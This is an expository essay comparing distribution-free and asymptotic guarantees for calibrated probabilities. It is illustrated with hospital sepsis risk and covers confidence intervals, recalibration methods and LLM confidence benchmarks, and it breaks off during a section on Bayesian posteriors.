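# Distribution-free and asymptotic guarantees for predicted probabilities, and the case for the former in safety-critical uses

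## Predicted probabilities and what can be guaranteed about them

Many models output a number between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question. A weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, a bank puts a borrower's chance of default at 4%, and hospital software puts a patient's risk of a dangerous event at 2%. People read these numbers as probabilities, but the usual ways of building a model do not ensure that they are. A model can rank patients well by risk and still assign a 2% risk to a group in which 6% have the event.

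Statisticians have therefore looked for guarantees, which are theorems that limit how far a reported probability can lie from the truth, and how often. A distribution-free guarantee holds for every distribution the data could have, whereas a model-based guarantee holds only if some assumption about the distribution's shape is true. An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit as the sample grows, and by itself implies nothing about the sample at hand. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, suggest that some safety-critical fields may require the distribution-free kind. Judging that claim requires deciding what "the truth" about a patient's risk is, and there are three candidates.

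### The setting

A hospital might use a model to score patients on admission for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next two days. The features X are all the information the model uses about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results. The label Y is 1 if the patient develops sepsis in that time and 0 otherwise. The model is a function f, and the patient's score is f(X), a number between 0 and 1. An unknown distribution P determines how often each combination of features and outcome occurs among people who come to this hospital. The hospital only sees patients drawn from P.

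The hospital knows the outcomes of its past patients and divides these patients into two sets. Developers fit f on the training set. They keep the calibration set out of training and use it afterwards to correct the scores or to attach a margin of error to them. The test case is a new patient whose record is known but whose outcome is not. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, work in this setting and treat f as fixed after training, so the only randomness comes from the calibration set and the test case. The definitions are the same whether f is a two-line formula or a deep neural network.

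The calibration cases and the test case are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn independently from the same distribution P. Nearly every guarantee depends on this assumption or a slightly weaker one. An epidemic or a new admissions policy can break the i.i.d. assumption.

### Three things a number could be right about

The most ambitious target is the patient's own probability, P(Y = 1 | X), which is the frequency of sepsis among all patients whose records match this one in every entry. If a record holds hundreds of entries, the hospital will probably never admit two patients who match, so it has no frequency to count. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, describes this target as typically unattainable. The target also depends on what the hospital records. If it starts to record one more blood test, X changes and P(Y = 1 | X) can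 change with it, though the patient is the same. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, had a related doubt about the "true" probability of rain on a single day. Defining it would require picking out days that were alike in all relevant respects, and forecasters might disagree about which days those were.

A less ambitious target is P(Y = 1 | f(X)), the event's frequency among patients with the same score. A hospital can estimate this by counting outcomes, because many patients can share a score of 2% even when no two share a record. But the frequency can be far from any patient's own probability. Suppose 1,000 patients score 2%, and half of them have a 0.5% probability of sepsis while the other half have a 3.5% probability. About 20 of the 1,000 will develop sepsis, so the score matches the group's frequency even though it is wrong for every patient in the group.

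The label itself is whether this patient develops sepsis, and even complete knowledge of P would not settle that. If every patient's own probability of sepsis were exactly one half, a statistician who knew P could state that probability without error but would still have to guess each outcome.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A model f is perfectly calibrated if P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). This means that the event occurs in 2% of patients with a score of 2%, in 20% of those with a score of 20%, and likewise for every other score the model produces. The definition concerns only frequencies among similar scores. It comes from weather forecasting, where Murphy and Epstein described it in 1967. Gupta and Ramdas take it from Dawid, who considers a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days he gave a 30% chance of rain.

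Gupta and colleagues prove that every perfectly calibrated score can be constructed by sorting patients into groups and giving each patient the event's true frequency in their group. Any rule for sorting the patients produces a calibrated score. A rule that puts every distinct record in its own group yields P(Y = 1 | X), the best possible score. Sorting patients by the weekday of their birth also yields a calibrated score, though presumably one that is useless for predicting the event.

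The most extreme rule puts everyone in one group. If 2% of the hospital's patients develop sepsis, a program that prints "2%" for each of them is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which of ten patients should get the one free monitored bed. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless".

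The missing quality is sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as the concentration of the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast is concentrated when it is near 0 or 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so the hospital could measure it before knowing any outcomes. For the same reason, sharpness is useless by itself, since a program that chose 0 or 1 by coin toss would be as sharp as possible. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

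DeGroot and Fienberg make a similar comparison, which they call refinement. Roughly, one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if its probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. The least refined always predicts the base rate, and the most refined predicts only 0 or 1 and is always right. They also show that the average of two calibrated forecasts need not be calibrated, so a hospital that averages two calibrated models may lose calibration. For example, with a base rate of 2%, averaging the forecasts of these two forecasters gives 1% for patients who will stay well and 51% for those who will fall ill, where the true frequencies are 0% and 100%.

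### Approximate calibration

Perfect calibration requires the exact frequency in each group, and no finite set of patients reveals that. Even the base rate is only an estimate. Gupta and colleagues therefore allow for an error and for a chance of failure. A model is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α,

|P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, there is at least a 90% probability that the reported probability is within one percentage point of the frequency among patients with that score. Both numbers matter, because every model is (1, 0)-calibrated and (0, 1)-calibrated. Since ε is an absolute error, a value of 0.05 may be tolerable around a score of 50%, but at a score of 2% it allows any frequency from 0 to 7%. For sepsis, that range includes both patients who could be ignored and patients who should be watched closely.

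An example from Gupta and Ramdas shows what the definition leaves open. Let the model produce only two scores. (The frequencies are far higher than the 2% above, which keeps the arithmetic easy.)

| Score | Share of patients | True frequency of the event | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Among 1,000 patients, the model predicts 180 events in the 900 with the low score, but 270 occur. It predicts 80 events in the 100 with the high score, and 60 occur. At ε = 0.1 the condition holds for the 900 and fails for the 100, so the model is (0.1, 0.1)-calibrated. (The paper gives the condition on α as α ≤ 0.9, but by its own definition it should be α ≥ 0.1.) The permitted 10% of failures covers the whole high-risk group, the patients for whom the hospital installed the model.

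Gupta and Ramdas call this reading of the definition marginal because it averages over both patients and the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. They also define a stricter, conditional version, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set, the error is at most ε for every score at once. The two-score model meets this version only if ε is at least 0.2.

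The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the mean over patients of |P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)|. Here it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, barely above the error in the large group and about half the worst error of 0.2. A "maximum" error can mislead as well if its definition weights the groups by size. Roth defines one that multiplies each group's error by its share of patients, to avoid measuring frequencies in tiny groups. In the example this maximum is 0.09, and it comes from the low-score patients, whose error is the smaller of the two.

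ECE is also hard to estimate in practice. When scores vary continuously, few patients share the same score, so analysts group the scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with the frequency of the event there. Errors of opposite sign within a bin then cancel. Suppose half the patients in a bin score 2% and have the event 6% of the time, while the other half score 6% and have it 2% of the time. The bin's average score and event frequency are both 4%, so the binned error is zero, though every score is off by four percentage points. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, warn that binned ECE can be arbitrarily far from ECE and is not a reliable substitute for it.

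Miscalibration also makes a model less accurate, and Roth shows by exactly how much. A model's squared error, the average of (f(X) − Y)², is also known as the Brier score. It is the sum of the average squared calibration error and a remainder. Replacing each score with the true frequency at that score removes the calibration error. For the two-score model, the average squared calibration error is 0.013 and the remainder is 0.213.

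| What the model reports | ECE | Worst error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.226 |
| 0.33 (the base rate) for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 0.3 or 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.213 |

The original model has a slightly higher squared error than a forecaster that always predicts the base rate, even though only the model separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Correcting the model's scores to 0.3 and 0.6 makes its error lower than the forecaster's, but this requires the true frequencies, which a hospital doesn't know.

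### Intervals and sets

A model can report a range instead of a single number. A confidence interval for a probability is a rule C that assigns each patient an interval containing the target probability with probability at least 1 − α. The target may be the patient's own probability, P(Y = 1 | X), or the frequency of the outcome among patients with the same score, P(Y = 1 | f(X)). A guarantee for the second is much weaker than the same guarantee for the first.

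Gupta and colleagues prove that, for frequencies among similar scores, confidence intervals and approximate calibration are nearly equivalent. If f is (ε, α)-calibrated, then the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε is a confidence interval at level 1 − α. Conversely, reporting the midpoints of any such intervals as new scores gives an (ε, α)-calibrated model, with ε equal to half the width of the widest interval. If the hospital has intervals of 1% to 3% for one group and 4% to 10% for another, it can report 2% and 7%, but ε is three percentage points for both groups, even though the first interval extends only one point either side of its midpoint.

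A prediction set is a rule S that assigns each patient a set of possible labels, with P(Y ∈ S(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this property marginal coverage, and it too is an average over patients. For a yes-or-no event, the set can be empty, {0}, {1}, or {0, 1}, which rules nothing out. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, assigning {0} to everyone meets a 95% guarantee, because the set contains the true label 98% of the time, but it misses every case of sepsis.

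A narrow confidence interval also does not guarantee a small prediction set. If every patient's own probability is one half, a confidence interval could in principle shrink to the single point 0.5. But a 90% prediction set must be {0, 1} for at least 80% of patients, however much data the hospital collects. The set can contain a single outcome for the remaining 20%, because half of those predictions will be wrong, which gives the maximum allowed error rate of 10%.

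## Two separate distinctions: assumptions about the data, and finite samples against the limit

A guarantee can be both distribution-free and asymptotic. "Distribution-free" refers to which distributions P the guarantee covers, and its opposite is "model-based". "Asymptotic" refers to the sample sizes at which the guarantee holds, and its opposite is "finite-sample". The two distinctions give four combinations, each with a well-known example. All four examples assume that the cases are i.i.d.

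| | Holds at every sample size | Holds only in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | t-interval for normal measurements | maximum-likelihood fit |
| Distribution-free | Clopper–Pearson interval for a yes-no event | nearest-neighbour estimate |

### The four combinations

Suppose a hospital measures the blood pressure of n patients to estimate the average μ among all its patients. The t-interval Cₙ is the sample average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the sample's standard deviation and t is a multiplier that depends only on n and the confidence level. (For ten patients and 95% confidence, t is 2.26.) If blood pressure follows a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, the coverage is exact:

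for every n ≥ 2 and every normal P: Pr(μ ∈ Cₙ) = 1 − α.

This holds equally for ten patients and ten thousand, though the interval is wider for ten. It does not extend to other distributions. For example, if a nurse instead records 1 for each patient who fell and 0 for each who didn't, and none of 100 patients fell, then s is zero and the interval is the single point 0.

A maximum-likelihood fit starts from a family of distributions indexed by a parameter θ and picks the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. Developers fit logistic regression this way, and usually also Platt and temperature scaling, two methods of correcting a model's scores. If the true distribution belongs to the family and some technical conditions hold, the estimate is approximately normal around θ in large samples. For the interval that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, this gives

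for every θ in the family: Pr(θ ∈ Cₙ) → 0.95 as n → ∞.

The guarantee needs both a correct family and a large sample, and the formula does not specify how large.

The nearest-neighbour method needs no family. To estimate one patient's probability of sepsis, the hospital finds the k past patients with the most similar records and reports the fraction of them who developed sepsis. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, proved that such estimates approach the truth for every distribution. The condition, as given in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994), is that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. A large k averages out the luck of individual outcomes, and a small k/n keeps the neighbours similar to the patient. With k = √n, for example, the hospital would use 100 neighbours out of 10,000 patients and 1,000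 out of a million. If q̂ₙ(X) is the estimate, then

for every P: the average of |q̂ₙ(X) − P(Y = 1 | X)| → 0 as n → ∞.

Statisticians call this property universal consistency. Stone's theorem gives no sample size that guarantees an estimate within a stated distance of the truth, so universal consistency does not make the patient's own probability attainable in practice.

The Clopper–Pearson interval estimates the rate p of a yes-no event from the number x of events among n cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, define its lower limit as the rate at which x or more events would have probability α/2, and its upper limit as the rate at which x or fewer would have probability α/2. (The lower limit is 0 if x = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if x = n.) The interval misses the true p only if the count is so high or so low that counts at least that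 extreme have a probability below α/2. High counts of this kind have a total probability of at most α/2, and so do low ones. Therefore

for every n and every P: Pr(p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α.

The binomial distribution in the proof follows from the outcomes being independent and sharing one rate, so it is not an additional modelling assumption. The single number p is enough to specify any possible P, which would not be true for a measurement such as blood pressure. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, defines distribution-free prediction in the same form, as an inequality at the actual sample size that holds "for all distributions P".

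### A 1% event and 100 patients

Most textbooks give a simpler interval for a rate, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed fraction and the square root is its standard error. The interval uses 1.96 because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many i.i.d. cases are approximately normal. For every rate p strictly between 0 and 1, the coverage tends to 95% as n grows. The textbook interval is therefore as distribution-free as the Clopper–Pearson interval, but it has no coverage guarantee at any particular sample size.

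Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and the hospital counts the cases among 100 patients. Each possible count gives its own pair of 95% intervals.

| Cases among 100 | Probability | Textbook interval | Contains 1%? | Clopper–Pearson interval | Contains 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0% to 0% | no | 0% to 3.6% | yes |
| 1 | 0.370 | −1.0% to 3.0% | yes | 0.03% to 5.4% | yes |
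| 2 | 0.185 | −0.7% to 4.7% | yes | 0.2% to 7.0% | yes |
| 3 | 0.061 | −0.3% to 6.3% | yes | 0.6% to 8.5% | yes |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.2% to 7.8% | yes | 1.1% to 9.9% | no |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.7% to 9.3% | yes | 1.6% to 11.3% | no |
| 6 or more | under 0.001 | starts above 1% | no | starts above 1% | no |

The textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only for counts of one to five, which together have probability 0.633 instead of the nominal 0.95. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the first row, where nobody develops sepsis. This happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 and makes both p̂ and the standard error zero. The interval then contains only zero, which, taken literally, would mean that the hospital's patients never get sepsis.

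For the same 100 patients without a case, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 3.6%, the rate p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025. The interval covers the true rate 98% of the time, more than required, but here it is wide enough to include rates more than three times the true one.

The example is one of many. Brown and colleagues calculated the textbook interval's coverage for many rates and sample sizes, and judged it "persistently chaotic and unacceptably poor". With 100 cases, the coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage can also fall as the sample grows. At a true rate of 50%, it is about 95% with 17 cases and about 92% with 40.

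Their most striking example has a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because counts are whole numbers. When exactly one event occurs, the interval's upper limit just reaches 0.5% with 591 cases but falls just short with 592. The probability of exactly one event is about 15%, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. Later drops are shallower, to 85.2% at 954 cases and 89.8% at 1,876.

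Textbooks try to exclude the bad cases with rules of thumb, such as requiring both np and n(1 − p) to be at least 5 or 10. In the sepsis example np is 1, so the interval should not be used under this rule, but a hospital cannot check this without knowing p. The rule is also too lenient. Brown and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the lowest coverage among the permitted rates approaches a limit of at most 87.5% if the threshold is 5, and at most 92.6% if it is 10.

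### Pointwise and uniform limits

The coverage can tend to 95% for every rate and still be this poor because each rate may need its own sample size. Let δ be some tolerance, say one percentage point. A pointwise limit means that

for every P there is an N such that, for all n ≥ N: Pr(p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 0.95 − δ.

A uniform limit reverses the order of the first two phrases:

there is an N such that, for every P and all n ≥ N: Pr(p ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 0.95 − δ.

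In the pointwise version, N can depend on P, so a rarer event may need a larger sample. A hospital that does not know P therefore can't use this version to decide how many patients it needs. In the uniform version, one N is enough for every distribution, but this is of little use until somebody works out N. Once N and δ are known, the uniform version is a finite-sample guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson interval satisfies the uniform version with N = 1 and δ = 0.

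The textbook interval has only the pointwise limit. If an event has rate p, a sample of n patients has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no events, and the interval then contains only zero and misses the true rate. For any fixed n, this probability approaches 1 as p approaches 0, so the coverage approaches zero. If the rate is 1 in n, the probability stays near 0.37 as n grows. The coverage is then about 63% for a 1% event among 100 patients, a one-in-10,000 event among 10,000 patients, or a one-in-a-million event among a million. A large enough sample would bring the coverage close to its nominal level for any one of these rates, but no sample size does so for all rates at once.

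### How slow universal consistency can be

Universal consistency is also a pointwise limit, and its N can be extremely large. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) considered rules that predict a yes-no label. He proved that for any such rule, and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the rule's error probability exceeds the lowest achievable one by more than aₙ at infinitely many sample sizes. For instance, aₙ could be one divided by the number of digits in n, which is 1/7 at a million cases and 1/10 at a billion. Therefore no rule approaches the lowest error at a specified rate for all distributions, as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) put it in *Slow Rates of Convergence*.

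The result also applies to predicted probabilities. If a rule predicts "yes" whenever an estimated probability exceeds one half, its excess error is at most twice the average error of the estimated probabilities. So if the excess error falls slowly, the estimated probabilities must also improve slowly.

For example, suppose that patients come in 100,000 equally common types, and that each type has a single outcome, fixed in advance by a coin toss. A sample of 1,000 patients includes at most 1,000 types. Averaged over the coin tosses, a rule trained on that sample does no better than guessing for the other 99% of patients, so it is wrong at least 49.5% of the time, and at least one set of outcomes gives an error rate that high. Somebody who knew the distribution P would never be wrong. After a million patients, nearly every type has appeared, and a rule that predicts each type's recorded outcome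 makes almost no errors. But if there were 100 million types, a million patients would cover at most 1% of them, and the rule's error rate could again be at least 49.5%.

Here the bad distribution changes with the sample size. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that in the slow-rate theorem, by contrast, a single distribution is bad for all n. Such a distribution can mix common types with ever rarer ones, so that new types keep appearing as the sample grows.

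The hospital also cannot tell how close its error rate is to the lowest achievable one. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (2003) show that any estimate of the lowest achievable error converges arbitrarily slowly for some distribution. If a nearest-neighbour rule is wrong about 20% of patients, the hospital can use fresh cases to put a Clopper–Pearson interval around that error rate, because each prediction is either right or wrong. But without further assumptions, it cannot learn whether the outcomes are inherently hard to predict or whether more data would help.

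Assuming smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar probabilities, makes it possible again to guarantee a rate of convergence. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) gives Stone's 1982 result that the worst-case squared error can fall no faster than n^(−2q/(2q + d)), where d is the number of features and q is the assumed degree of smoothness. With q = 1 and ten features, the exponent is −1/6, so halving this error takes 64 times as many patients. The guarantee is then also model-based, because it covers only distributions that are as smooth as assumed.

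### The case for asymptotic methods

Worst cases of this kind may bear little resemblance to the data from any real hospital. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that a uniform guarantee lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas in practice the data source is fixed and the learner can collect more from it. They study problems in which some candidate rule is perfect, or candidate rules come arbitrarily close to perfect. In some of these problems, the error falls exponentially with n for each fixed P, although the worst-case error over all P falls only in proportion to 1/n.

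The objection is fair, but the speed depends on constants that differ from one P to the next. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules, one of them perfect, and picks any rule that fits all n cases. The probability of picking an imperfect rule is at most 1,000 × (1 − e)ⁿ, where e, which the hospital doesn't know, is the smallest error rate among the imperfect rules. With 200 cases, this bound is below one in a million if e is 10%, but if e is 0.1%, it exceeds 1 and is therefore useless.

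A stronger argument for asymptotics is that a well-chosen approximation is often accurate at moderate sample sizes. The Wilson interval uses the same central limit theorem as the textbook interval, but it computes the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂, so it contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). If none of 100 patients has sepsis, it runs from 0 to 3.7%, almost the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval. When the true rate is 1%, it contains that rate 92% of the time, so most of the textbook interval's failure came from a poor choice of standard error. The Wilson interval still has no uniform guarantee of 95% coverage. With 100 patients, its coverage drops to about 84% at a true rate just under 0.18%, and at every larger sample size its coverage is about as low for some rarer event.

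Asymptotic intervals can also be shorter. For 50 events in 100 cases, the Wilson interval is 19.2 percentage points wide and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 20.3. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, among others, for small samples. Other exact intervals are less conservative, but Brown and colleagues estimate that these can still be about 10% longer on average than Wilson's.

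In the comments printed with their article, statisticians disagree about what "95%" should mean. Casella argues that a 95% interval should cover the truth at least 95% of the time, and Corcoran and Mehta prefer too much coverage to too little. Brown and colleagues reply that most statistical models are only approximately right, so a stated 95% can only mean "close to 95%". This defence is weaker for yes-no events than for most data because, as they concede, the binomial model can hold with very high precision.

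Analysts can also check an asymptotic method by simulation. They choose a distribution, draw many samples of the size they have, and count how often the interval covers the known true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, did this for tests of language models in which each answer is right or wrong, drawing the true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They consider the method appropriate for tests with thousands of questions. But an average like this can hide poor coverage in the cases that matter most for safety, because only about 2% of the simulated accuracies lie within one percentage point of 0 or 1, where the coverage is 63% or less.

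For a yes-no event, the check can be nearly complete because one number describes the distribution. Brown and colleagues could calculate the coverage on a grid of 2,000 rates between 0 and 1. But no grid can cover the possible distributions of a patient record with hundreds of entries, so a simulation tests the method only on distributions the analyst thought of. The hospital's own distribution may not resemble any of them.

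## Probabilities that rest on a model: fitted curves and Bayesian posteriors

Most methods for correcting a model's scores fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. Developers choose the family of curves in advance, so the corrected probabilities are right only if some curve in that family has the right shape. Bayesian methods similarly assume that one of the theories of the data under consideration is true.

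### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Both methods start from the logit of a score s, which is z = log(s/(1 − s)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 88% has a logit of 2, and 12% has a logit of −2. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability.

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, reports σ(az + b) instead of s. To find a and b, the hospital runs its trained model on the n patients in the calibration set and records each patient's logit zᵢ and outcome yᵢ. Any trial values of a and b give each patient a probability pᵢ = σ(azᵢ + b). The hospital then computes the log-loss,

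−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

which is large if outcomes that occurred had low probabilities. A computer searches for the a and b with the smallest log-loss, and the hospital applies them to every new patient.

Temperature scaling outputs σ(z/T) and fits only the temperature T, a positive number. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, this is Platt scaling with b = 0. It preserves the ranking of patients and never moves a probability across 50%.

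Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, define scaling methods as choosing the curve in a given family with the smallest loss on the calibration set. As the calibration set grows, each curve's average loss approaches its expected loss, so under some technical conditions the fitted curve approaches the one with the smallest expected loss. Expected log-loss is smallest when the reported probabilities equal the true frequencies, so a curve fitted with log-loss converges to the true curve if the family contains it. If the family doesn't contain it, some error remains no matter how much data is added.

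For example, suppose that a model gives half of all cases a logit of 2 and the other half a logit of −2.

| Logit | True frequency | Original score | Temperature scaling, unlimited data | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

Because the two logits are opposite, temperature scaling must report some q for the first group and 1 − q for the second. The expected log-loss is

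−½ [0.70 log q + 0.30 log(1 − q)] − ½ [0.05 log(1 − q) + 0.95 log q] = −0.825 log q − 0.175 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.825, where T is about 1.29. With 1,000 calibration cases, the fitted q has a standard error of about 0.012, and with a million cases about 0.0004. A confidence interval for T would therefore become very narrow while both reported probabilities stayed 12.5 percentage points too high. The low-risk group is worse off than before, because its reported risk has risen from 11.9% to 17.5% and its true risk is 5%.

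Checking only top-label calibration would miss this error. Top-label calibration compares the model's confidence in its predicted label with how often that label is right, and Kumar and colleagues note that earlier work on models with many classes often measured nothing else. Here the model predicts "event" for the first group and "no event" for the second, always with 82.5% confidence, and it is right in 82.5% of cases overall.

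Platt scaling would correct both groups, with a ≈ 0.95 and b ≈ −1.05, because two parameters are enough to match two frequencies. The same curve gives 26% at a logit of 0. If the model also produced that score and the true frequency there was not 26%, no Platt curve would fit all three groups. Other families of curves have similar limits, and Gupta and colleagues prove that no scaling method can be calibrated for every distribution.

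Because of this assumption, scaling needs less data. Kumar and colleagues state that it needs on the order of 1/ε² cases to reach a calibration error of ε, provided that the family contains a curve with an error that low. Reporting the observed frequency in each of B bins needs about B times as many cases. They propose a hybrid that first fits a curve and then reports the curve's average value in each bin. They prove that, with enough cases, the hybrid's squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus ε². This guarantee is weak if the best curve is poor. For the temperature curves in the example, it would allow a root-mean-square error of about 0.18 even with unlimited data. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many patients it needs.

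### Measuring the error that remains

A hospital that measures the remaining error, instead of assuming it is small, can still underestimate it. The usual method sorts scores into bins, and errors of opposite sign within a bin can cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins there is a distribution on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

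To see whether this matters in practice, they tested VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. Of the 50,000 validation images, they used 20,000 to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, as in earlier work, the root-mean-square calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. With finer bins, they found that it was at least twice as high. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

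Fine bins can make even a perfectly calibrated model appear to have errors, because the observed frequency in a small bin differs from the true frequency by chance. With 100 bins, 25,000 cases and frequencies near 50%, the apparent error would be about 0.03. Kumar and colleagues recommend an older estimator from meteorology that subtracts an approximation of this bias. It makes the error of a model with finitely many outputs easier to measure, but it cannot detect errors that cancel within a bin.

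A hospital that cannot measure the error has to trust the method's assumptions. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) object in *h-calibration* that many recalibration methods rely on unverified assumptions, such as Gaussian, beta or Dirichlet distributions, which can contradict one another from study to study. They are promoting their own method, but the objection does not depend on whether that method works.

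### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the event's frequency never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration cases by score. Wherever a frequency is lower than the one before it, the method pools the neighbouring cases and gives them their average. If four equally large groups, in order of score, have event frequencies of 2%, 6%, 4% and 9%, the method reports 2%, 5%, 5% and 9%.

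In the example with two logits, isotonic regression would approach the correct values of 0.70 and 0.05. Its assumption is much weaker than that of Platt scaling, but it can still fail. If a recording fault gave some healthy patients very high scores, the true frequency would drop at the top of the range, and no rising curve could fit that drop. Isotonic regression can also give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. If none of the lowest-scoring calibration patients had the event, it predicts 0% for later patients with similar scores, and the log-loss becomes infinite if even one of those patients has the event.

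### How the methods perform

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that modern networks were less well calibrated than older ones, despite making fewer classification errors, and that temperature scaling was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. Deep-learning researchers' interest in temperature scaling largely dates from this paper. The networks they tested are now old, and later comparisons are less favourable to simple scaling.

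In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers and 30 yes-no prediction tasks with tabular data. Platt scaling reduced log-loss by 9.75% on average but helped in only 49.8% of runs, so the average depends on some large gains. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible three-parameter curve, reduced log-loss by 13.7% on average and helped in 67.1% of runs. Venn–Abers prediction, which has a distribution-free guarantee, had the largest average reduction, 14.2%, and helped in 63.2% of runs.

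Isotonic regression reduced squared error by 3.7% on average but slightly increased log-loss. It occasionally predicted 0% or 100%, which may explain the difference, since log-loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than squared error does.

CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICL, a network pre-trained for tables, were among the best classifiers, and both generally had a lower log-loss without recalibration. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fitted curve, because each recalibrated model had fewer cases to train on than the original, with the rest set aside for calibration. The study also excluded distribution shift and did not test temperature scaling.

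Chatbots raise the same problem when users ask them how sure they are. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier scores, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so these differences are not due to calibration alone.

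Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found far larger errors on harder questions. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state the chance for each. They excluded 13 problems, mostly because the problems were already solved or badly formulated. The average stated probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but the model settled 9 of them, or 10.3%.

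The stated probabilities still contained information. The model settled four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. Recalibration is meant to correct probabilities that rank problems usefully but have the wrong values. Temperature scaling could not correct these, because every stated probability was 50% or more and no temperature can bring such a number down to 10%. Platt scaling could, though nine successes are very few to fit a curve to. The fitted curve would also apply only to problems the model had selected in the same way, and selecting problems that look solvable probably favours those whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

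### Bayesian probabilities

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability P(τ) to each candidate theory τ of how the data arise. After seeing data D, the Bayesian updates the prior to a posterior,

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

and reports the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

Suppose there are only two theories, that 1% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis or that 5% do. The prior gives each a probability of one half, so before seeing any data, the Bayesian reports a 3% risk for the next patient. If one of the first 100 patients develops sepsis, the posterior is 92% for the lower rate and 8% for the higher one, and the reported risk falls to 1.3%.

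These reports are perfectly calibrated on average over the prior. If q is the reported probability P(Y = 1 | D), then

The probability that Y = 1 given a report q, P(Y = 1 | q), is the average of P(Y = 1 | D) over all data sets D that lead to that report.

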